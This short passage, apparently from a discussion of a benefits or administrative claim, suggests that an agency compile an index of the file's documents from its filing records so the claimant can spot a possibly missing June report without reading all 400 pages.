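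The agency can reduce the work by giving the claimant and the reviewer an index with the date, author and subject of every document, along with any passages about walking distance. It should compile the index from its filing records, because the search may have missed the June report. The claimant knows which appointments she attended, so she can check 60 titles for a missing report in a few minutes, even if she couldn't read all 400 pages.
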